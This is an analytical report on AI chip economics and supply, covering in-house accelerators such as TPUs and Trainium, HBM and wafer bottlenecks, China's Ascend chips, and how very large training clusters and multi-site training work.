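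Chen and colleagues tested Trainium3 in November 2026 by replaying real sessions of AI coding agents. It delivered more performance per dollar than every other chip in the comparison except Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. EconoTimes reports that it delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Nearly all of this advantage comes from price, since a GB300 costs 2.2 times as much per hour and Trainium3 performed only 4% better. Trainium3 was also slower to start answering, taking 4.5 seconds for the slowest tenth of requests, compared with 1.8 seconds for the GB300.

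These are the best comparisons available, but they are not fully independent of the chips' makers. Google's engineers tuned the software for the Ironwood tests, and Amazon's chip team helped validate the Trainium3 experiments. Each headline result also comes from a single model, and the hourly costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates.

The evidence that Microsoft's Maia saves money is weaker. Microsoft told investors that Maia 200 was up to 40% cheaper to operate than Nvidia's latest chips, but TechRadar notes that Microsoft did not name the GPU system it compared against. Chen and colleagues list TPUs, Trainium3 and OpenAI's Jalapeño among the chips on InferenceX, but not Maia.

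Geopolitechs' *Are TPUs beating GPUs?* argues that Nvidia's systems are worth their higher price because they produce far more usable output. The InferenceX results contradict this for some inference tasks and support it for others.

InferenceX does not cover training, where the case for in-house chips depends on assumptions about utilisation. Patel and colleagues assume that a GB300 achieves 30% of its peak speed in training. They estimate that Anthropic rents TPUs from Google for $1.60 an hour, 41% below the cost of a GB300, and so would match the GB300's cost per useful operation at a utilisation of only 19%. At 40%, Anthropic's cost per useful operation would be 52% lower. They consider 40% plausible, partly because Nvidia advertises peak speeds that its chips can't sustain, but this is a forecast.

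High utilisation requires a lot of engineering. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon claims that when training a model made up of many specialised sub-networks, Trainium3 achieves 20–30% utilisation with standard PyTorch code and over 40% with hand-written kernels. Ibarra and colleagues report that getting the first model to run well on Google's new PyTorch software for TPUs took hundreds of engineering hours. Some models also fit the hardware poorly. One step in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, works on blocks 128 numbers wide, so it can use at most half of Ironwood's 256-wide grid.

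For a large developer, porting costs little compared with the saving. Renting 600,000 TPUs at $1.60 an hour each costs about $8.4 billion a year, and 200 engineers at an assumed $1 million each would add only 2.4%. A laboratory with 1,000 TPUs would pay $14 million a year, and five such engineers would add more than a third. Delays may matter more than the expense, especially for experiments. A researcher trying an unusual design may have to wait for someone to write a new kernel, and the experiment may run sooner on a GPU that costs twice as much.

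### How much extra compute the saving buys

Suppose AI chips make up a share s of the total cost of compute, and designing them in-house cuts their price by a fraction d. The cost of a given amount of compute falls from 1 to 1 − s·d, so the same budget buys

1 / (1 − s·d)

times as much. If s is 0.6 and d is 0.5, the cost falls to 0.7 and the budget buys 1.43 times as much compute. The value for d corresponds to the earlier example of a partner that charges twice the production cost, and the value for s is near the middle of the range above.

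In years of compute growth, this gain equals the logarithm of 1.43 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year, the gain is worth 0.26 years, or about three months. If it grows threefold, roughly as fast as OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts grew from 2023 to 2025, the gain is worth about four months.

| Chips' share of cost (s) | Price cut (d) | Compute for the same budget | Months gained at 4x a year | Months gained at 3x a year |
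|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.14x | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25x | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.43x | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.67x | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.82x | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The last row unrealistically assumes that the company avoids Nvidia's entire margin and pays its design partner nothing. If s is 0.6, even free chips would be worth only eight to ten months, because the company would still have to pay for everything else.

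SemiAnalysis' estimates suggest that 1.43 may be somewhat low for Google. By those estimates, Google's chips cost 44% less in total than Nvidia's and have a 10% lower peak speed, so the same money buys 1.6 times as much compute, worth four to five months. But the formula assumes that a company buys only in-house chips. If Microsoft spends 10% of its budget on Maia, as analysts expect for early 2027, the assumptions behind the 1.43 figure give it about 4% more compute, worth two weeks at most.

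### Why the gain comes once

A company that switches to in-house chips can remove Nvidia's profit margin from its costs only once, and it has no other margin that large to remove. For the gain to recur, its chips' performance per dollar would have to improve faster each year than that of Nvidia's chips.

If the company's performance per dollar improves 10% more each year than Nvidia's, it gains about one extra month of growth every year. If it improves 10% less, Nvidia erases an initial 1.43-fold advantage in just under four years.

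Nvidia's chips have been improving quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 can process about 17 times as many tokens per second as an H100 using 8-bit numbers, while costing only about 70% more to own. That is about ten times as many tokens per dollar, although the estimate compares the best configuration of each chip and much of the gain comes from software. In the same analysis, software alone made one type of Nvidia GPU up to 14 times faster.

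Amazon promises that Trainium4 will have ten times the 4-bit compute of Trainium3. Patel and colleagues point out that Trainium3 runs no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. Roughly a factor of two of the increase may therefore come from adding a speedup that other chips already have, which Amazon can't repeat in the next generation.

Faster design could give a cloud company an advantage with each new generation of chips. According to Computertrends, Amazon says that teams of AI agents took about a week to do circuit design work that had taken its engineers months, and that the resulting circuit was almost 30% more energy-efficient. If that claim holds for whole chips, Amazon could release new generations more often. But Nvidia can use AI agents too, so Amazon would gain an advantage only by using them better.

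A late chip also has less time to earn back its cost. Amazon made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025. A year later, it began offering servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which outperform Trainium3 on the InferenceX benchmark. According to Goldstuck, Amazon says these servers have 2.5 times the inference performance of its GB300 servers.

Nvidia could also respond by cutting prices. If it halved them, its gross margin would still be 50%. Patel and colleagues argue that OpenAI has already saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips without using any TPUs, because Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI rather than lower its prices. Whether this counts as a saving is debatable, since Nvidia would get shares in return. Nvidia's gross margin was still 75% in mid-2026, so it had not made deep price cuts across the board by then.

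Competition from in-house chips could lower GPU prices. That would reduce the advantage of having an in-house chip, but it would also make compute cheaper for everyone who buys GPUs, including developers that never use one.

### Extra compute or extra profit

When Google rents out TPUs, it keeps part of the saving as profit. Patel and colleagues estimate that Ironwood costs Google 44% less than a GB200, while a large customer such as Anthropic pays up to 30% less. At the full 30% discount, Google would keep about a third of the saving. SemiAnalysis' later figures imply a smaller markup, about 17% over Google's own cost.

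Amazon may start keeping more of what it saves by designing its own chips. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 chips to outside customers in 2027 and that its chip division now accounts for its own profits and losses. This separate accounting gives the division a reason to price its chips just below Nvidia's instead of close to cost. Amazon has passed on savings before, and it estimates that Graviton, its in-house general-purpose server processor, saved cloud customers $4.9 billion in the past twelve months, Goldstuck reports.

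Developers can also pass savings on to customers. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by about 67% when it released Opus 4.5, and Patel and colleagues link the cut partly to cheaper compute from TPUs. But lower prices attract more use, which leaves less compute for research.

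## Whether in-house chips add to the world's supply of computing power

A company that gets compute at half price can buy more of it, provided somebody can make the extra chips. Almost all of these chips depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers, whoever designs them. More chip designers increase the world's compute only if these suppliers expand or the new designs get more compute out of the same supplies. The suppliers were close to their limits in 2025 and 2026, so in-house chips have probably changed who gets compute more than how much exists.

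### Who uses the factories' output

Leading AI chips, including TPUs, Trainiums and Nvidia's GPUs, are all made in roughly the same way. TSMC makes the processors on a wafer, a 30-centimetre disc of silicon, and cuts them apart. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the HBM. TSMC then places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin sheet of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. A shortage at any of these steps therefore affects every designer.

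Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used more than 90% of the packaging capacity and of the HBM, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. It infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on the number of AI chips that year.

The companies don't publish these shares, so Epoch AI estimated supply and demand separately. To estimate the supply of wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue by an estimated price per wafer. For example, TSMC earned about $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 from 3-nanometre wafers, its most advanced type in wide use that year. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, or about 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of the market. For packaging, Epoch AI relied on industry reports of TSMC's monthly capacity, and for HBM it started from Micron's statement that the market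 was worth about $35 billion. To estimate demand, it multiplied the number of chips each designer had made by the materials in each chip, then added an allowance for units that fail in production.

Epoch AI's more detailed quarterly model gives slightly lower shares for 2025: 87% of packaging, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced wafers.

| Designer | Share of packaging, 2025 | Share of HBM by value, 2025 |
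|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google (TPU) | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon (Trainium) | About 7% | 6% |

Amazon's packaging share is the 87% minus the other three shares. By these figures, Google's and Amazon's in-house chips took about a fifth of the packaging capacity and a seventh of the HBM. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, since Epoch AI can't see how much memory Google, Amazon and their partners hold in stock. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts Google's and Amazon's combined share of HBM at 17%. Neither estimate includes Microsoft's or Meta's chips.

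The tightest input changed from packaging to HBM during the period. The four designers used 99% of packaging capacity around the start of 2025, but their share fell to about 85% as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. One reason is that newer chips carry much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, up from 80 in the H100. The other reason is that US export controls cut off most Chinese buyers at the end of 2024. Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December, just before the controls took effect.

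Wafer supply was a more flexible limit than HBM or packaging because most wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that AI chip designers could outbid the makers of those products for wafers without waiting for a new factory. HBM and packaging had few other buyers left to outbid.

### The squeeze on 3-nanometre wafers

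That changed in 2026, when Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved their main AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, known as N3. In March, SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) warned of the resulting shortage and listed N3 wafers, memory and data centres as bottlenecks. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites SemiAnalysis figures that put AI at just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and a projected 86% in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which also covers older 5-nanometre wafers, but they mean that AI companies will soon have few other N3 customers left to outbid.

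Phones are the main remaining source of wafers for AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers now used for smartphones would be enough to make 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPUv7s. Some wafers are already moving from phones to AI, partly because of memory. HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones. Phone prices then rise and sales fall, which frees TSMC wafers for AI chips.

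Memory chips are still in short supply. The research firm Omdia expects bottlenecks until at least 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026). Omdia forecasts that global chip revenue will grow by 94% in 2026, with memory making up more than half of the total. Since the factories were already busy, much of that growth probably comes from higher prices.

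Smaller parts can hold up production too. CNA's *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck* reports that a Broadcom manager said in March 2026 that lasers and circuit boards were scarce. He also said that until a few years ago he would have called TSMC's capacity "infinite".

### The displacement argument

If every chip needs an input whose supply is fixed, in-house chips such as TPUs displace Nvidia's GPUs without adding to the total.

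The argument can be made precise. Suppose HBM is the scarce input. A chip that provides *c* units of compute and carries *m* gigabytes of HBM gets *c/m* units of compute out of each gigabyte. Moving one gigabyte from a GPU to an in-house chip therefore changes the world's compute by

c/m (in-house chip) − c/m (GPU).

If the two chips use memory equally well, the change is zero. The formula doesn't include the price of the chips. A company that saves money by avoiding Nvidia's margin can offer more for memory, but if no more memory exists, the higher offer raises the price of memory and memory makers get part of the saving.

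The argument fails if the in-house chip gets more compute from each unit of the scarce input or draws on a source that other chips don't use, or if orders for it lead suppliers to build capacity they would not otherwise build.

### Compute per gigabyte of memory

A fixed stock of 288 million gigabytes of HBM would equip one million B300s or 1.5 million of Google's Ironwood chips (TPUv7), which have 192 gigabytes each. The table shows what the stock would yield if it all went into one type of chip, based on peak 8-bit speeds and counting an H100 as 2 petaFLOP per second.

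| Chip | Chips made | Peak speed per chip (petaFLOP/s) | Total in H100-equivalents | Total memory bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 1.0 million | 5 | 2.5 million | 8.0 |
| Google Ironwood | 1.5 million | 4.6 | 3.5 million | 11.1 |
| Google TPU 8t | 1.3 million | 6.3 | 4.2 million | 8.7 |
| Nvidia R200 (Rubin) | 1.0 million | 17.5 | 8.8 million | 19.2 |

The Nvidia speeds and bandwidths come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The article lists the B300 at 10 petaFLOP per second, but the table uses half that because the article's H200 figure is twice the usual one. The TPU 8t's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed.

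Ironwood provides more compute than the B300 from the same amount of memory. If half of the memory goes to Ironwood and half to the B300, the total is about 3 million H100-equivalents, 19% more than if Nvidia gets all of it. Ironwood also did better in the SemiAnalysis tests described earlier, where one chip serving many users processed about 5% more tokens than a B300. Because Ironwood has two-thirds of the B300's memory, that is nearly 60% more tokens per gigabyte of HBM. But the B300's extra memory would be worth more with larger models or longer conversations, and its 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks, would put it well ahead on peak speed.

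The result reverses when the comparison is with Rubin. Splitting the memory equally between Ironwood and Rubin gives about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 30% less than if Rubin used all of it. Rubin would still be ahead of both TPUs if its listed speed also had to be halved. Rubin uses a newer type of memory, HBM4, which takes more factory capacity per bit, so the same memory factories could equip fewer than a million Rubins. But Ironwood would come out ahead only if that number fell below 400,000.

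Comparing the chips per wafer gives a similar result. The 700,000 Rubins that SemiAnalysis estimates could be made from a quarter of the phone wafers have a combined peak of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The 1.5 million TPUv7s that the same wafers could yield have about 3.5 million and also need more HBM. Peak speed overstates Nvidia's advantage if its GPUs achieve lower utilisation than TPUs, as SemiAnalysis assumes for training. But at 30% utilisation for Rubin and 40% for the TPUs, Rubin would still do about a third more work per wafer.

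An in-house chip can therefore increase the world's computing power if it replaces one generation of Nvidia chip but reduce it if it replaces the next. Nvidia's Rubin only became available in late 2026, so most in-house chips so far have competed for memory with older Nvidia designs, and their effect on the world's computing power was probably small in either direction.

### Other suppliers

Packaging is the easiest input to get from another supplier. Chip designers that use Intel's EMIB instead of TSMC's CoWoS leave more of TSMC's packaging capacity for others. In October 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that CoWoS was still customers' first choice but acknowledged that competitors could be attractive on cost in some cases, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*. By then packaging was no longer the tightest limit on chip supply, and a chip packaged by Intel still needs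 HBM and usually a TSMC wafer.

Broadcom signed a $200 billion deal with Samsung in July 2026 that covers memory, chip manufacturing and advanced packaging through 2030, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. Processors that Samsung makes for Broadcom don't use TSMC's wafers, so this part of the deal could add to the world's supply of computing power. But Samsung is already one of the three HBM makers, so unless the deal pays for new memory production, it only reserves memory for Broadcom that another chip designer would have bought.

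Amazon's Trainium3SR avoids the memory shortage by using no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it needs more silicon instead, and advanced wafers are now scarce too.

### New factories

The supply of every input can grow over several years. TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later, and industry reports put its capacity at around 100,000 by the end of 2026. It is also expanding wafer production. Wei told investors that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. The company plans to spend a record $60–64 billion in 2026. Because of strong demand, it has added another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

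In-house chips contributed to this growth in capacity only if TSMC would have built less without them. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's use of packaging wafers rose from 187,000 in 2024 to 377,000 in 2025, and Google's rose from 51,000 to 81,000. By these figures, Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the growth and Google for a tenth. If Google had bought GPUs instead, Nvidia would have placed larger orders, and TSMC might have built much the same factories.

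A better argument for in-house chips is that they make new factories a safer investment. A factory takes years to pay for itself, and a supplier may hesitate to build one for a single customer whose orders could collapse. The risk is lower with several large buyers that have their own designs and sign long contracts. Customers have begun to offer such commitments. Samsung is moving its large customers to contracts of three to five years, and Epoch AI cites reports that some customers offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and their machines. SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC has underestimated demand for years. If so, more firm orders might well have led it to build sooner. The size of this effect is unknown because no published figures separate the orders that in-house chips added from those they took from Nvidia.

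Expanding chip supply is also slow. Factories started because of orders in 2026 will mostly produce chips from 2028, so the displacement argument is strongest for the next year or two and weakens after that.

### Electric power and capital

Chips also need a building with electricity and money to pay for everything. Whether cheap in-house chips increase the total supply of computing power depends on which of these is the limit. If memory is the limit, a lower price doesn't produce any more chips. If money is the limit, a lower price increases the supply because the same budget pays for more chips. If electricity is the limit, the gain depends on how much compute a chip provides per watt.

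In September 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company "can ship significantly more" than it was forecasting. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that his forecast reflected both the availability of data centre sites and unreliable supplies, and that he worried whether customers could install the chips in time. A suitable site needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment, which can take years to arrange. Anthropic is spreading one of its projects over five sites, totalling 1.4 gigawatts, so that several developers can build in parallel.

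By October, Broadcom's Tan was saying that capital would be the company's biggest constraint as it overcame its wafer and memory shortages, according to Yong in *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. 聯合新聞網's *英特爾與博通執行長示警 融資恐成AI發展最大瓶頸* reports that he thought the memory shortage might be over in a year and the wafer shortage in 2028 or 2029. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, made a similar point about the cost of capital and said investors would eventually want to see returns.

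Hock Tan's view reflects Broadcom's position. In March he said Broadcom had secured all the components it needed through 2028, as CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* reports. Techzine's *Broadcom AI companies currently dependent on external chipmakers* says these include HBM. Broadcom therefore has less reason to worry about memory than a company still looking for it. Broadcom also helps finance some of its customers, so it sees their money problems directly. But Benzinga's *Why Broadcom CEO Hock Tan Called Anthropic and OpenAI 'Two Geniuses'* (2026) reports that only two of Broadcom's six large AI chip customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, need such help.

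Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion over five years to rent TPU capacity, and Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion of it, according to Digitalic. OpenAI's chip project with Broadcom ran into an $18 billion financing problem, as Gardizy reported in *OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag*.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. It cites nearly $50 billion that investors lent for Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion even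 without this protection, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt.

This shows that a frontier developer could borrow on that scale in early 2026 with a large supplier's backing. It is weaker evidence about later years, when the sums will be several times larger and Broadcom and Google will already have guaranteed a great deal of debt. Epoch AI and Tan could both be right, because Epoch AI's claim is about the near term and Tan's is about the next few years. If capital becomes the main limit around 2028, the savings from in-house chips will start to buy additional compute just as the new factories open.

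In-house chips may also bring in additional financing. Google and Broadcom back Anthropic's debt because they benefit when it uses TPUs, and their guarantees attract lenders who might have refused Anthropic alone. But Nvidia has made similar offers to its own customers, so without in-house chips some of this money would probably have gone into GPUs.

### China's in-house chips

Chinese companies have strong reasons to design their own chips, because US export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell them. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon all design their own. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that the controls also bar Chinese designers from using overseas factories for advanced AI chips. Since December 2024, the controls have also blocked sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China is a test of how much compute a country can get from good chip designers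 when it has limited access to the factories.

Huawei's early output depended heavily on stock from abroad. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and projected that it would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Many of these chips used processors from a stockpile of 2.9 million that TSMC had made and Huawei had obtained by getting around export controls.

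Huawei's Ascend processors now come mainly from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Under its baseline forecast, Ascend production needs at most 20,000 wafers a month. But SMIC is slower than TSMC and wastes more silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JPMorgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes.

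Even so, memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even after using stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. With Chinese-made HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has developed its own HBM with CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, but nobody outside the two companies knows how fast CXMT can expand production.

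Weak processors make the memory shortage worse. The Ascend 950PR, a current Huawei chip, uses 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to reach 1 petaFLOP per second at 8 bits, while Google's Ironwood uses about 42 gigabytes for the same speed. By the same formula used for displacement, a gigabyte of HBM yields about a third as much peak compute in the Ascend as in Ironwood.

Huawei wants to make about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. At half an H100 each, they would amount to about 375,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly half of what Google produced in the first quarter of 2026 alone, which Epoch AI estimates at 310,000 TPUv7s, or about 710,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware doubts whether it can get enough factory capacity and HBM (*Cambricon targets 500,000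 AI chips in 2026*).

Demand in China is well above this. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company could not satisfy its home market and so had no plans for a full international launch. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Their combined peak computing power equals that of about 80,000 H100s, less than a sixth of the computing power at OpenAI's Abilene campus in March 2026.

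Chinese chips are nonetheless the clearest case of in-house design adding to world supply. An Ascend made from SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory uses nothing that would otherwise go to Nvidia or Google, so all of its compute is additional. The HBM that Samsung can no longer sell to China, by contrast, has gone to American designers. Export controls also wasted, for a time, some of the scarce capacity that chip designers share at TSMC and the memory makers. Nvidia wrote down 600,000–700,000 finished H20 chips in 2025 after the US government restricted their sale to China, and at the end of that year it held another 700,000 or so H200s that it probably meant to sell there.

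## What very large clusters make possible

In late November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis had about as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The largest site in August 2024 had the equivalent of about 80,000. If bigger clusters permit training runs that smaller ones do not, growth this fast should advance frontier AI. The size of the effect depends on whether such a site can work as one machine and whether its users want to use it that way.

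### From a rack to several sites

The fastest links join small groups of chips. In Nvidia's GB200 system, each of the 72 GPUs can read the others' memory directly, at very roughly a tenth of the speed of reading its own. A network about ten times slower than these links connects the groups, carrying perhaps 50 to 100 gigabytes per second per chip. Hundreds or thousands of groups on one network form a cluster.

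Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre, or campus, if they stand close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator. It warns that the buildings "may or may not be networked together", so its figure for a campus is an upper limit on the size of any cluster inside it. SemiAnalysis used a narrower definition in *xAI's Colossus 2*, where it called the older Colossus 1 the largest "single-coherent cluster" then operating, excluding Google because Google trains across several data centres. Companies that do this join distant campuses with optical fibre so that chips hundreds of kilometres apart can work on the same training run.

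### How a training run is divided

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the chips process a batch of text and then adjust the model's stored numbers.

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes of memory during training, because the chips keep several working values alongside each parameter. A chip with 192 gigabytes can hold just over 1% of that, so the developer might spread one copy of the model over 128 chips.

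Eight chips share each layer. Each chip holds an eighth of the layer's numbers, multiplies the same input by them, and exchanges partial results with the other seven before the next layer can start. These exchanges happen thousands of times in a step, so developers keep them within a group of chips that has the fastest links.

The developer also divides the model by layer. Sixteen groups of eight chips each hold a sixteenth of the layers and pass their results along like an assembly line. Much less data moves this way, but the last group has nothing to do at the start and the first has nothing to do at the end. If there are *p* groups and the developer cuts the text into *m* pieces, the idle share of the time is

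(p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

With 16 groups and 16 pieces, the chips are idle 48% of the time. With 150 pieces, they are idle 9% of the time.

To use more than 128 chips, the developer makes more copies of the model and gives each copy different text. With 768 copies, the run uses 98,304 chips. At the end of each step, the copies average their adjustments so they stay identical. Each chip exchanges only the adjustments for its own 1/128 of the model. That is about 31 gigabytes of traffic, which takes 0.6 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second.

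The exchange takes little time compared with the calculation. Training takes about six operations per stored number per token, so a batch of 60 million tokens needs 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the step takes about nine seconds. The chips can do most of the exchanging while they calculate.

### Why size makes this harder

If the developer uses four times as many chips on the same batch, the calculation takes 2.3 seconds, but the exchange still takes 0.6. With eight times as many, the exchange takes more than half as long as the calculation, and it becomes difficult to fit the exchange into the time the chips spend calculating.

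A larger batch restores the balance, though only up to a point. More text per step gives a better estimate of how to adjust the model, but once that estimate is good, further text adds little. Extra chips then help mainly by shortening each step, and the exchanges between chips limit how short a step can get.

Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. Suppose each chip, with its share of cables and servers, causes one interruption every six years. A cluster of 100,000 chips then stops every 32 minutes, and one of 500,000 chips about every six minutes. If each restart takes five minutes, the smaller cluster loses 14% of its time to restarts and the larger one 44%. The chips must also repeat any work done since the model was last saved. Engineers therefore save the model more often, keep spare machines running, and let other copies of the model continue training while one recovers.

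The number of physical chips matters here, and a figure in H100-equivalents doesn't show it. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 300,000 H100-equivalents when nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. At that ratio, its current 818,000 H100-equivalents would be about 1.3 million chips. Colossus 2 has nearly twice the computing power with fewer than half as many chips, so a run that uses all of Colossus 2 should, other things equal, involve fewer parts that can fail.

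### Training across sites

The argument for joining several campuses is that a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that if past growth continues, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site. It suggested that companies might split training runs between locations instead.

Dividing the work by data makes this practical. Suppose two sites each hold half of the 768 copies. Each site adds up the adjustments from its copies and sends the other a single combined set, which is 2 terabytes at two bytes per number. For the transfer to finish in half of a nine-second step, the link must carry about 3.6 terabits per second. A single pair of optical fibres can carry several times that much, and the chips' connections inside the cluster have a combined capacity roughly ten thousand times the link's.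 Distance adds little delay, because a signal takes about six milliseconds to travel 1,100 kilometres through fibre. The same delay would make the exchanges within a layer too slow, so each copy of the model has to stay at one site.

A developer can reduce the traffic further by letting each site train alone for, say, 500 steps before combining the results. The example would then need only about 3.5 gigabits per second on average. But the sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and may learn less from the same amount of computation. There is little public evidence about how well this works for a frontier model.

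Microsoft built its Fairwater data centres in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 700 miles apart, for training across sites. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company spread them out partly to draw on several sources of power. According to ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters*, linked sites can finish training "in just weeks instead of several months". This claim is more promotion than measurement, since adding chips shortens any run. Meta says its next step is a training network across several regions, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*.

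Google may already get much of the benefit of a giant campus without having one. Its sites in Omaha, Papillion, Council Bluffs and Lincoln are all within about 100 kilometres of one another. Together they had roughly 510,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's figures, about the same as OpenAI's whole Abilene campus.

One enormous campus therefore seems to be a convenience more than a requirement. It saves the developer from building long-distance links and synchronizing separate sites. But a company that can link medium-sized sites well doesn't have to wait for a single grid connection of several gigawatts. The limits on batch size apply equally to both approaches.

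### How fast the largest systems have grown

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured growth using 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Their performance rose 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold. Power rose 2.0-fold a year, and hardware cost 1.9-fold. Companies' systems grew faster (2.7-fold a year) than public-sector ones (1.9-fold). The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but it is less likely to miss the largest systems because they are the hardest to hide.

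Growth has since been faster. The leader in March 2025, Colossus 1, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. At the older rates, the leader in late November 2026 would have had just under a million H100-equivalents and needed about 1,000 megawatts. Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million, and its computing equipment alone could draw 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase per year. The data cover about two years and count whole campuses, whether or not they work as one cluster.

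The table below compares the best-known sites using Epoch AI's estimates. Computing capacity is in H100-equivalents. Electrical power is for computing equipment only; cooling and other overheads add 20–50%. The last column shows the months from clearing the land to the first working chips.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Chips | Operating | Planned total | Months to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
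| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,475,000; 1,246 MW | 1,824,000; 1,531 MW (2027) | 8 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,019,000; 824 MW | Same | 16 |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Trainium2 | 818,000; 1,037 MW | 1,746,000; 1,925 MW (2028) | 16 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Nvidia B300 | 770,000; 676 MW | 1,164,000; 1,022 MW (2028) | – |
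| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Nvidia B200 | 769,000; 636 MW | Same | 30 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Nvidia B200 | 446,000; 369 MW | 4,528,000; 2,263 MW (2028) | 33 |
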